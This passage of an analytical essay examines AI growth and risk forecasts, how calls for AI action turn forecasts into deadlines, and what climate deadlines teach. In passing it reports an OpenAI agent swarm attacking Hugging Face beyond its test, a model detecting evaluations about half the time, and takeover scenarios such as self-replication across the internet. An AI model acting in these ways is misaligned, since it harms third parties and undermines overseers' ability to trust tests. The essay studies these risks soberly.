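| 80% | 5 | 6.9% |
| 90% | 10 | 10.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 21.2% |
| 99.8% | 500 | 29.6% |

An AI system could meet LEAP's definition of AGI, which sets a 90% threshold for non-physical tasks, without causing explosive growth. Even in an economy with no physical work, the other 10% of tasks could limit output to ten times its present level if only people could do them. Going from 90% to 99% automation would raise that limit tenfold again, the same proportional increase as going from no automation to 90%.

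The table is a deliberately strict case. Insurers might accept drone photographs instead of a visit to the roof, and customers might accept a slightly worse service for a much lower price. The easier the remaining human work is to replace, the less it limits growth. On the other hand, displaced workers may not all be able to move, and AI that runs on expensive chips will cost money to use.

More detailed models also predict moderate growth, for similar reasons. Filippucci, Gal and Schief allowed AI to spread unevenly across industries and found that it would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, according to Karger and colleagues. As some products get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on services that AI has hardly improved, so those services increasingly determine average productivity growth, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

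### What separates the models

The forecasts differ because they rest on different assumptions about how much essential work people would still have to do, and for how long. In Acemoglu's estimate, people still do most of it. In Korinek's model with 18% growth they do none, and in bottleneck models they do a share that may be small but that machines can't easily take over. Someone could therefore accept the arithmetic of all these models and still expect anything from 2% growth to 20%.

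Evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle how AI affects jobs and wages. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. According to Karger and colleagues, Danish researchers found a similar fall but no link to whether a firm had adopted AI, while other studies found that wages in exposed industries hadn't dropped and that the overall mix of occupations was stable.

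These findings fit Acemoglu's picture of the present, but they are also roughly what the other models would predict for 2026, because AI still does a limited share of paid work. The models give very different results only as the human share of work gets close to zero, which has not happened in any country.

Research inside AI companies may be the closest thing to a test of bottlenecks. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, while METR estimated that the company's progress had only about doubled. The staff reports are weak evidence, but a bottleneck would produce a gap in that direction. If the gap closes over the next few years without a matching increase in chips, that will be evidence against bottlenecks, at least in software. Physical work would need a separate test, because building a robot takes much longer than copying a program.

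### Forecasts of extinction and disempowerment

Economic forecasts mostly leave out the outcomes that advocates of urgent action fear most. The AI Impacts survey is again the usual source for estimates of those. Portfolio reports that researchers in the December 2024 round gave an average 18.3% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

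The average is higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. About a quarter answered 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the lower quartile as 1%, so the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to about 25%. He takes this as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. That is a fair reading, although researchers who say 5% and 25% may well agree that the risk deserves serious work.

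The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if the middle respondent moves from 5% to the next popular answer, 10%, the median doubles. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. In 2023, the share giving more than 10% was already between 41.2% and 51.4%, depending on the question's wording, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*.

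Wording therefore made about as much difference in 2023 as the passage of a year did. One version of the question asked about the next hundred years and another had no time limit, yet IFLScience reports 5% for both, mistakenly calling the median a mean. The two answers are consistent only if respondents think nearly all the risk falls within a century. It is at least as likely that many of them thought the chance was small but real and answered 5% without thinking much about the date.

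Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern. This is consistent with the 10% median, because a person can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about something nearer. But it shows how a closed question can direct attention to an outcome that few would have raised themselves.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models the same survey question. Their answers do little to confirm the 10% figure, because the models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about these surveys.

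### Three very different uses of 10%

The 10% median from AI Impacts covers extinction or disempowerment, with no time limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as estimating a greater than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade. A constant risk of about 1% a year would add up to roughly 10% over a decade. Someone who gives 10% with no time limit could believe that the risk in any one decade is far smaller.

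*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers nearer and often much smaller disasters. It reports a Delphi study that questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. If organizations and governments took no new AI-specific precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. With practical precautions in place, five risks stayed above 10%.

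"Catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on the scale of global democratic collapse. But $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so a software failure that cost that much would hurt the world economy badly for a short time without changing its course. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move a risk above or below 10%.

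The probabilities also can't simply be combined. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. If they were different descriptions of the same few events, that chance could be as low as the largest single figure, 21.5%. The combined probability is presumably somewhere between, because the categories overlap considerably. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in at least two of them.

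Forecasts are much lower when the definition is stricter. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and the AI experts gave 5%. The experts' figure was nearly seven times higher even though the question had a clear threshold and a date. Both groups answered before ChatGPT appeared and might give higher figures now.

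### The missing date

None of these surveys establishes when an outcome would become irreversible. AI Impacts included permanence in its description of the outcome. Saeri and colleagues listed "authoritarian lock-in" among their examples of catastrophic harm, but the experts rated it together with deaths and financial losses. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast whether any of the ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism, which some countries have escaped.

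The Svenska Dagbladet poll came closest, because it concerned a permanent loss of human control before 2050. But that date refers to the loss itself. The last chance to prevent it could come years earlier, for example when companies build systems that nobody can later shut down, or only days before. Two researchers who both answer 10% might therefore disagree about whether the time to act is 2027 or 2045.

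## How forecasts become deadlines in calls for action on AI

No survey shows when the chance to steer AI would run out, but people calling for action usually name a date. More than 300 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two nonprofits launched at the United Nations in September 2025. Red lines are bans on especially dangerous uses or behaviors of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi, who blogs as thezvi, reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

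Three more appeals followed that autumn. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly. In November, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) argued for slowing down immediately in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause the same month, in the post that presented their new forecasts.

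| Appeal | Date or period | What might happen by then | Probability given | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | End of 2026 | The "window for meaningful intervention" may be closing | None | An enforceable international agreement |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None | AI research speeds up beyond human control | None ("a real risk") | Tools for slowing down later |
| Amodei | 6–12 months | A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet | None | Slower progress and outside evaluators |
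| Christiano | About a year | AI could become able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 with no slowdown, as an interviewer put it | A slowdown now |
| Lifland and colleagues | End of 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" with no slowdown | A pause, then an international agreement |

### Where the dates come from

The end-of-2026 deadline comes mainly from the diplomatic calendar. The organizers of the red lines call planned to pursue it at an AI summit in India in February, a UN meeting in Geneva in July and the General Assembly in September. They also cited a forecast that AI would be able to copy itself and spread across the internet, perhaps as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. That forecast is a reason to act soon, but not specifically by December 2026. It also only covers when AI will gain this ability, and governments might still be able to intervene afterward.

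The signatories want an agreement in operation by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. The organizers are less strict in their suggested next steps, where they would accept a General Assembly resolution that had only been initiated by then, or a statement by ministers that opened negotiations.

By the summer of 2026, the organizers could report six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that the White House has since taken steps toward an incident hotline with China and published a voluntary accord with AI companies. Neither sets international prohibitions. As of December, an enforceable agreement before the end of the year looks out of reach, although a few governments could still announce negotiations. If they don't, the organizers can ask for the same thing in 2027, and they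 would probably be right to, which would mean that the end of 2026 was not a point of no return.

Other periods are round numbers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recalls the 2023 open letter whose signatories asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The entrepreneur Emad Mostaque has named a thousand days. Usually nobody has calculated a round number like these, though it can still have a basis, since careful forecasters also round their answers.

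Amodei presented his timeline of six to twelve months as a worry. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that didn't call for it. He fears that a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The world could recover from such a disaster, and he doesn't claim otherwise. He expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI improves without better safeguards.

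Calls for action also take dates from companies' own schedules. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set March 2028 as an internal target for an automated AI researcher. A target can motivate staff and attract investors even if the company expects to miss it, so quoting March 2028 as the date when AI will start to build itself treats a plan as a prediction.

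Christiano's dates come more directly from a forecast. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he pointed to a burst of mathematical discoveries by AI in October, which he thinks surpassed the previous decade's progress, and asked what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. The analogy is therefore a reason to take the possibility of rapid progress seriously, but it isn't enough to predict when that progress would happen.

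Paul Christiano has given several time frames. In a lecture, he described a high risk of AI takeover within three years and a "material risk" within six to 18 months. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* summarizes an interview in which Christiano spoke of a severe risk within six to twelve months. Christiano said there was "a reasonable chance" of AI far better than people within a year. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, gave the figure of 1 in 3 for AI powerful enough to overthrow the government.

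Christiano also puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast as they can. If the 50% applied to a world in which such powerful AI arrives within a year, which has a 1 in 3 chance, the chance of both would be about 1 in 6. That would still justify drastic precautions, but someone who remembers only "50%" and "a year" will think the risk is three times as large.

Some appeals name a condition instead of a date. Over 50,000 people have signed a 2025 open letter seeking a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, according to the Center for AI Safety. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei has suggested checkpoints. If a company's model reached a set level of ability, the company would have to show that the model had certain safety properties before developing it further.

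A condition, unlike a date, doesn't become obsolete when progress is faster or slower than expected, but someone has to judge whether a company has met it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra model detected that researchers were testing it. Good behavior in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model has detected the test.

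### What gets lost on the way

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development. A campaigner then announces that AI will escape human control in 2027, so this is our last year to act. The campaigner's claim differs from the forecast in four ways, though each change may seem like a harmless simplification. It turns a 30% chance into a certainty, replaces automated research with a loss of control, leaves out the condition that nobody slows development, and adds that the outcome is final.

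The probability is easily lost when a forecast is repeated. Rodriguez told her audience that an Anthropic cofounder thinks AI could be improving itself with no humans involved as soon as 2027. She was probably referring to Jack Clark, who in May gave about a 30% chance of something like this by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. Her sentence is accurate, but her audience couldn't tell from it whether the probability was 3%, 30% or 80%.

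The period a forecast covers can also get shorter when it is repeated. The Indian Express reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had quit because he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade. Days later, Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* described warnings from Anthropic researchers that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If these were the same warnings, Mint's description left out the probability and shortened the period from ten years to about four.

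The same phrase about AI timelines can refer to several events, and a forecast for one doesn't give a date for the others. In November, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such language for extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. thezvi lists six events that people may mean when they discuss timelines: the creation of an AI system with certain abilities, its effect on the physical world, the point of no return, the end of meaningful human involvement in AI research, a visible takeover, and everyone's death.

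Forecasts lose their conditions in ordinary news summaries. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reported that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. These estimates, from Saeri and colleagues, were for a scenario in which nobody took new precautions, but Semafor left that condition out. Readers could reasonably conclude that the experts thought prevention would probably fail, when the study suggested that precautions would help a great deal.

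The same article described the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" as joining calls for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly reported that the letter contains no such call. The employees who signed it wanted the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development, in case people later decided to use them. Many may have signed because they could support having a way to slow AI without supporting a pause now.

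Calls for action on AI usually express irreversibility with a metaphor. A "window" that "closes" suggests a moment after which nothing can help, but the organizers of the red lines call offered evidence only that AI was becoming more capable and harder to control. Christiano gives more of an argument for acting early. He thinks AI companies' security is so weak that if they built very powerful AI and then delayed using it, someone would probably steal it or the methods for making it. A slowdown at that point would have greater downsides and achieve less than one that started before the AI existed. If he is right about security, this is a good reason to prefer an early slowdown, but it doesn't show when action would stop being useful.

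### AI 2027 in the press

*AI 2027* shows how hard it is to keep a forecast separate from its headline. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was later. The scenario was set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By publication, 2027 was only his most likely single year, or mode. In a lopsided forecast, the mode can come well before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%.

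Some coverage soon dropped this distinction. Capacity described 2027 as the scenario's "central estimate". Observer (2026) first reported the view that AI could plausibly surpass people across a meaningful range of tasks by 2027, then called this AGI, and by the next paragraph was counting down to "that prophesied AGI moment".

When the authors published a new model at the end of 2025, newspapers reported a long delay. The Guardian said Kokotajlo had rolled back his timeline for "AI doom", though the date was for AI that can code on its own. The Irish Examiner carried the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. TechCentral.ie reported that the authors now expected such AI in the early 2030s instead of 2027.

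The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles reporting a delay in its forecasts contained substantial errors. Journalists had compared the old forecast's mode (its most likely year) with the new model's median, which accounted for part of the apparent delay. They had also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's settings by default. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by perhaps two years, but the articles gave readers the impression of a delay of about five.

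Forecasters who complain that journalists leave out uncertainty share the blame, and should include it in their own headlines. AI 2027 put 2027 in its title and its forecasters' later medians in a footnote. The forecasters had considered setting the story a year later, but decided that the extra work would hardly change its implications. In November 2026 they published a post whose title said that the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, looked as if it would happen in 2027 "after all". The post itself described a superhuman AI researcher as likely that year only if nobody deliberately slowed development.

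Observer also made a better point, that companies shouldn't plan around an AGI date. Its writer estimated that even if AI stopped improving, its effects would take more than a decade to spread through businesses and institutions. That estimate is a guess, but a gradual change has no obvious deadline for action, and someone waiting for 2027 might neglect existing problems.

### Deadlines for going faster

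People also use urgency to argue for speed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump gave no date or probability, but his slogan has the same structure as a deadline claim. It depends on the assumptions that AI will bring decisive power, that whoever gets it first will keep it, and that moving faster now will determine who that is. China's government did set a date in 2017, when it published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

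It is doubtful that the winner of a race to build advanced AI would keep its lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. If so, American efforts to win the race would partly benefit China. A short lead could still be decisive if AI improved itself quickly enough, so the argument for racing depends heavily on the speed of that improvement and on how well companies can keep secrets.

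Amodei uses urgency to argue both for and against slowing AI development. In his November essay he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he also wanted companies to slow down. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the lead. Both men worry about China, and much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe.

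In September, Amodei had also given a humanitarian reason for speed. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Patients who may die before a cure arrives face a real deadline. The harm to society from waiting adds up each year, which is a strong reason to avoid needless delay, but it doesn't make cures impossible after a certain date.

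Competition creates much shorter deadlines. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary, but that none can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors.

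People in the technology industry have also turned forecasts into a personal deadline, advising one another to get rich before AI creates a "permanent underclass". The idea is that once machines do all the work, wages will collapse and people who own nothing will have no way to acquire anything. Korinek's model, described earlier, shows how wages could collapse, but the underclass would be permanent only if governments never redistributed the wealth of AI's owners through taxes. The advice also includes no date after which it would be too late to earn a fortune. It can still speed up AI development if many people respond by joining or investing in AI companies.

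### Why a deadline can be reasonable

The best argument for a deadline is that it helps people act together. A government that would sign a treaty if others did may wait indefinitely unless they all agree on a date. In October 1996, before anyone had written a treaty banning landmines, Canada's foreign minister invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign one, and more than 120 signed. Nothing about landmines required that particular date. The red lines organizers cite this treaty as proof that smaller countries can create binding rules even when the largest military powers refuse to join. The example is less encouraging for AI, because the United States and China, where most of the leading companies are, would have to take part.

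Waiting for certainty can also mean starting too late, because governments can easily spend four years on a single law. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei pointed out that AI took only four years to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Even a slow forecast can lead to an early deadline. The LEAP experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If negotiating a treaty and training inspectors took eight years, someone willing to accept at most a 20% chance of being late would need to start by 2031, decades before the panel's median date for AGI. Such a deadline can be sensible, as long as the speaker presents it as the latest prudent time to start and not as the date when AGI will arrive.

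Forecasters can lose credibility when deadlines based on their forecasts pass. Zvi, in *AI #194*, warned readers not to treat the November predictions as assurances, and argued that forecasters should lose some credibility if 2027 passes quietly, but not all of it. For example, suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives superintelligence a 1 in 3 chance within a year while the other gives it 2%. If the year passes without superintelligence, your confidence that the first was the better forecaster should fall from 50% to about 40%. A forecaster who promised superintelligence within the year should lose much more credibility.

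### Who benefits from urgency

Critics often suspect that warnings about AI are advertising, because a company that warns its product is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January 2026 read partly as "a positioning statement", and Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Anthropic went public on 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Eleven days later, Amodei announced new limits on how the company would use its models. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

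A rise on a single morning proves little about his motives, but investors evidently didn't expect the limits to hurt the company much. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. It is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He points out that even if AI took six more generations of models to reach a critical level, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

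The small sacrifice fits the theory that Amodei wants a reputation for caution without giving up much. It also fits his own explanation that a company acting alone would only lose its lead. A better test would be whether Anthropic accepts strict limits that also bind its competitors, especially limits that would reduce its revenue.

Campaigners have interests as well, though usually smaller financial ones. Their influence, donations and speaking invitations depend on people believing the problem is urgent. Zvi, who regularly warns about superintelligence, mentions in *AI #196* that people trust him to distribute large sums to causes he supports. Christiano leads an AI safety nonprofit and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he has reasons both to emphasize the danger and to play it down. He gave his lectures in a personal capacity.

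Some behavior is hard to explain by self-interest. The researcher who left Anthropic pledged to donate his equity. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates back by several years, although keeping the earlier dates would have brought them more attention and spared them headlines about their mistake. This suggests that they follow the evidence as they see it. Their current forecast may still be wrong, since sincere people often misjudge dates, but critics would do better to challenge the forecast than the motive.

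## What climate campaigns and experiments show about deadlines

Climate campaigners set deadlines long before AI campaigners did, and several of their dates have already passed. The best-known deadline, "12 years to save the planet", spread in late 2018 after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, published a report on global warming of 1.5°C.

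### How a range became 12 years

According to the headline statements of the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018), the world was likely to reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at its current rate. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least 66%, so the date could fall outside that range. Chestney and Chung (2018) gave the whole range in the first sentence of their Reuters story. The Guardian's headline gave the world 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe, and 12 years from 2018 is 2030, the earliest year in the range.

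A typical estimate would have been much later, at about 2043. The report's summary for policymakers (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018) put warming so far at about 1.0°C, increasing by about 0.2°C per decade. At that pace, the remaining half a degree to 1.5°C would take 25 years.

The year 2030 also had a better basis in the report. In the models that kept warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. A campaigner could fairly have said that the world had 12 years to cut emissions nearly in half, but that deadline applied only to the 1.5°C target. In most models, staying below 2°C required a cut of only about 25% by 2030. If the world misses the 45% cut, warming will probably exceed 1.5°C, but people can still prevent further warming beyond that.

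### From a temperature to a countdown clock

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of a deadline to 1992, when governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining the word. From the mid-1990s, policymakers increasingly treated 2°C of warming as the limit, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added a more ambitious goal of 1.5°C. Scientists had meanwhile found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. That let them convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before reaching that limit. Dividing the budget by a year's emissions gives the time remaining, which research institutes in Canada and Germany now display on countdown clocks.

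The IPCC produced its own range by extending the observed warming trend, but its report also gave several carbon budgets. Each budget implies a different deadline if emissions continue at the rate of the time, 42 billion tonnes a year.

| How scientists measure global temperature | Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget left at the end of 2017 (billion tonnes) | Years left | Year it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
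| Air temperature everywhere | 66% | 420 | 10.0 | 2027 |
| Air temperature everywhere | 50% | 580 | 13.8 | 2031 |
| Air over land, water at the sea surface | 66% | 570 | 13.6 | 2031 |
| Air over land, water at the sea surface | 50% | 770 | 18.3 | 2036 |

The deadline therefore depends on how much risk people accept and how they measure temperature, as well as on scientific uncertainty. Allen and colleagues estimate that uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower the budget by 400 billion tonnes. A budget of 580 billion tonnes would then last between 4 and 23 years, so a clock that counts it down in seconds looks far more precise than it is.

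The calculation also assumes that emissions stay constant, so cutting them delays the deadline. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, a budget of 420 billion tonnes would last 20 years instead of 10, because average emissions over the period would be half as high.

### What the critics object to

Asayama and colleagues think a deadline can have the opposite of its intended effect. A government that can't meet a date may look for ways to postpone it. It could decide that only the temperature at the end of the century matters, so that a few decades above 1.5°C don't count as failure. It could also support solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. That would hold the temperature down without removing carbon dioxide, so it would have to continue until someone removed it.

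Asayama and colleagues compare this to borrowing time, and cite psychological research in which scarcity led people to borrow too much. Such research is weak evidence about how governments behave. However, the IPCC's models already relied on similar borrowing. Every modeled pathway that limited warming to about 1.5°C included removing between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, or between 2 and 24 years' worth of emissions at the 2017 rate.

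A second worry is that talk of an emergency could make emergency powers seem acceptable. In the months after the IPCC report, campaigners persuaded the British parliament and many cities and universities to declare a climate emergency. Hayes (2021) notes in *The climate emergency* that the scientist James Lovelock had called for suspending democracy to fight emissions. Lovelock wrote this in 2009, though, long before the 12-year deadline, and neither Hayes nor Asayama and colleagues name a government that has followed his advice.

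Deadlines can also lead people to neglect other aims. A government that cares only about its emissions in 2030 might raise fuel taxes sharply and leave poor households to bear the cost. Asayama and colleagues expect alarming messages to appeal mainly to people who are already worried and to alienate others whose support is needed for a lasting policy.

Their most fundamental objection is that a deadline implies a cliff edge, with safety on one side and collapse on the other. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer and one of the paper's authors, told the news site Grist in 2025 that no scientific analysis of these temperature thresholds has found such an edge. He described climate change as a risk that grows gradually, unlike an asteroid strike.

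Hulme is right about the climate as a whole, but parts of it may have thresholds. According to Allen and colleagues, warming of around 1.5°C to 2°C could trigger instability in the Antarctic ice sheet or the irreversible loss of Greenland's, raising the sea by several meters over hundreds or thousands of years. They expected coral reefs to decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. Arctic sea ice, by contrast, could recover within decades if temperatures fell again. So climate change can cause irreversible losses, but at different temperatures that scientists know only roughly, and no single year is the deadline for preventing them all.

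Even the critics accept that deadlines can move people to protest. Asayama and colleagues point to the youth climate movement as evidence that the 12-year figure may have increased people's sense of urgency. Hayes partly credits emergency language for political action on climate, or at least for political talk about it. It is hard to tell how much credit it deserves. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC report, so the deadline didn't start the movement, but it gave protesters a memorable line to repeat.

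### What happened when the dates passed

In 2017, Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris Agreement at the United Nations, and six co-authors published an appeal in Nature called "Three years to safeguard our climate". They listed targets for 2020 and warned that if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after that year, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". After the three years, environmental policy researcher Jesse Reynolds checked the latest figures for Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines*.

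| Target for 2020 | Latest figure in June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| Electric vehicles make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| Cities upgrade at least 3% of buildings a year to zero or near-zero emissions | Less than 1.5% renovated to any standard (2019) |
| The financial sector mobilizes at least $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion (2018) |
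| Annual green bonds exceed $810 billion | About $255 billion (2019) |

Reynolds found that the world had met none of the specific targets. Emissions fell in 2020 only because of the pandemic, and by mid-June they were back to within 5% of their 2019 average. Despite having more than 60 co-signatories and the backing of a leading journal, the appeal didn't bring about the changes it asked for in time. It may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how much electric cars or renewables would have grown without it.

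Reynolds expected missed deadlines to discourage supporters and give opponents grounds for attack. His older examples include Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and Al Gore's 2006 statement that the world had ten years before a point of no return. Hayes adds two warnings from 2008. The campaigner Andrew Simms gave a limit of 100 months, which ran out in 2016, and Prince Charles gave one of 18 months.

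The catastrophe Ehrlich predicted didn't happen, but Figueres and her co-authors predicted that a temperature goal would slip almost out of reach, and for 1.5°C they seem to have been right. The IPCC's next major report, in 2021, projected that the world would pass 1.5°C between 2030 and 2035, according to an article carried by the Bangkok Tribune. Grist reported that 2024 was the first calendar year above that level and, according to two new studies, a sign that the long-term average was crossing it too.

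The campaigners who chose 2030 may therefore have been nearly right, or even a little late, about when warming would reach 1.5°C. But they were wrong to treat that date as a deadline for saving the world. Each further increase in temperature makes the damage worse, so cutting emissions is still worthwhile after 1.5°C. People who believed in the deadline could wrongly conclude that it isn't.

Hulme prefers the approach of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which also have a target date of 2030. People can use the date to measure progress, but it isn't presented as a point of no return. If the world hasn't ended extreme poverty by then, nobody will conclude that it should stop trying.

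### An alarming message in 63 countries

Campaign histories can't show what would have happened without the deadline, but experiments can compare people who see an urgent message with people who don't. Earlier experiments on climate messages had produced mixed and inconclusive results, according to *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), possibly because researchers used different tasks and measures. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) avoided that problem by testing 11 messages at once on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A comparison group read a passage from *Great Expectations* instead.

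One of the messages used "doom and gloom" to make people feel bad about the consequences of climate change. It raised their willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1% (94% credible range 9.8% to 14.6%), by far the largest average gain reported for any message on belief, policy support or sharing. The largest gain in belief in climate change was only 2.3%. The largest gain in policy support was 2.6%, from a message that asked people to write a letter to a child of the future.

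The alarming message did worse on a task that took effort. At the end of the study, participants could look through up to eight pages of 60 numbers each and pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 47. The researchers paid for a tree for every page completed. Participants completed about five pages on average, and those who had seen the alarming message completed fewer than the comparison group. None of the 11 messages increased the number of trees.

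The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, which may explain some of the reduction, since people may set aside only so much time for a survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, five messages increased tree planting, but the alarming one wasn't among them. They suggest that a frightening message may also make a small contribution like planting a tree seem pointless.

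The results give some support to Asayama and colleagues' worry about alienating people. The alarming message reduced support for climate policies among participants whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. But it made even skeptics more willing to share information, so a message can spread widely and still lose support among the people a campaign most needs to persuade.

This experiment tested alarm rather than deadlines. The message closest to a deadline asked people to imagine themselves in 2030, when it would be clear whether the world could still keep warming below 2°C, and to write a letter from then to their present self. It strengthened belief even among skeptics and raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief. That is mildly encouraging for campaigners who use dates, but the effect may have come from the several minutes participants spent picturing their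 own future. A proper test would give two groups the same message, with a date in only one group's version.

In a linked experiment, behavioral scientists and members of the public tried to predict the American results. The scientists predicted changes in belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted changes in tree planting. A campaigner's confidence that a deadline will make people act is therefore weak evidence that it will.

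### The pull of short deadlines

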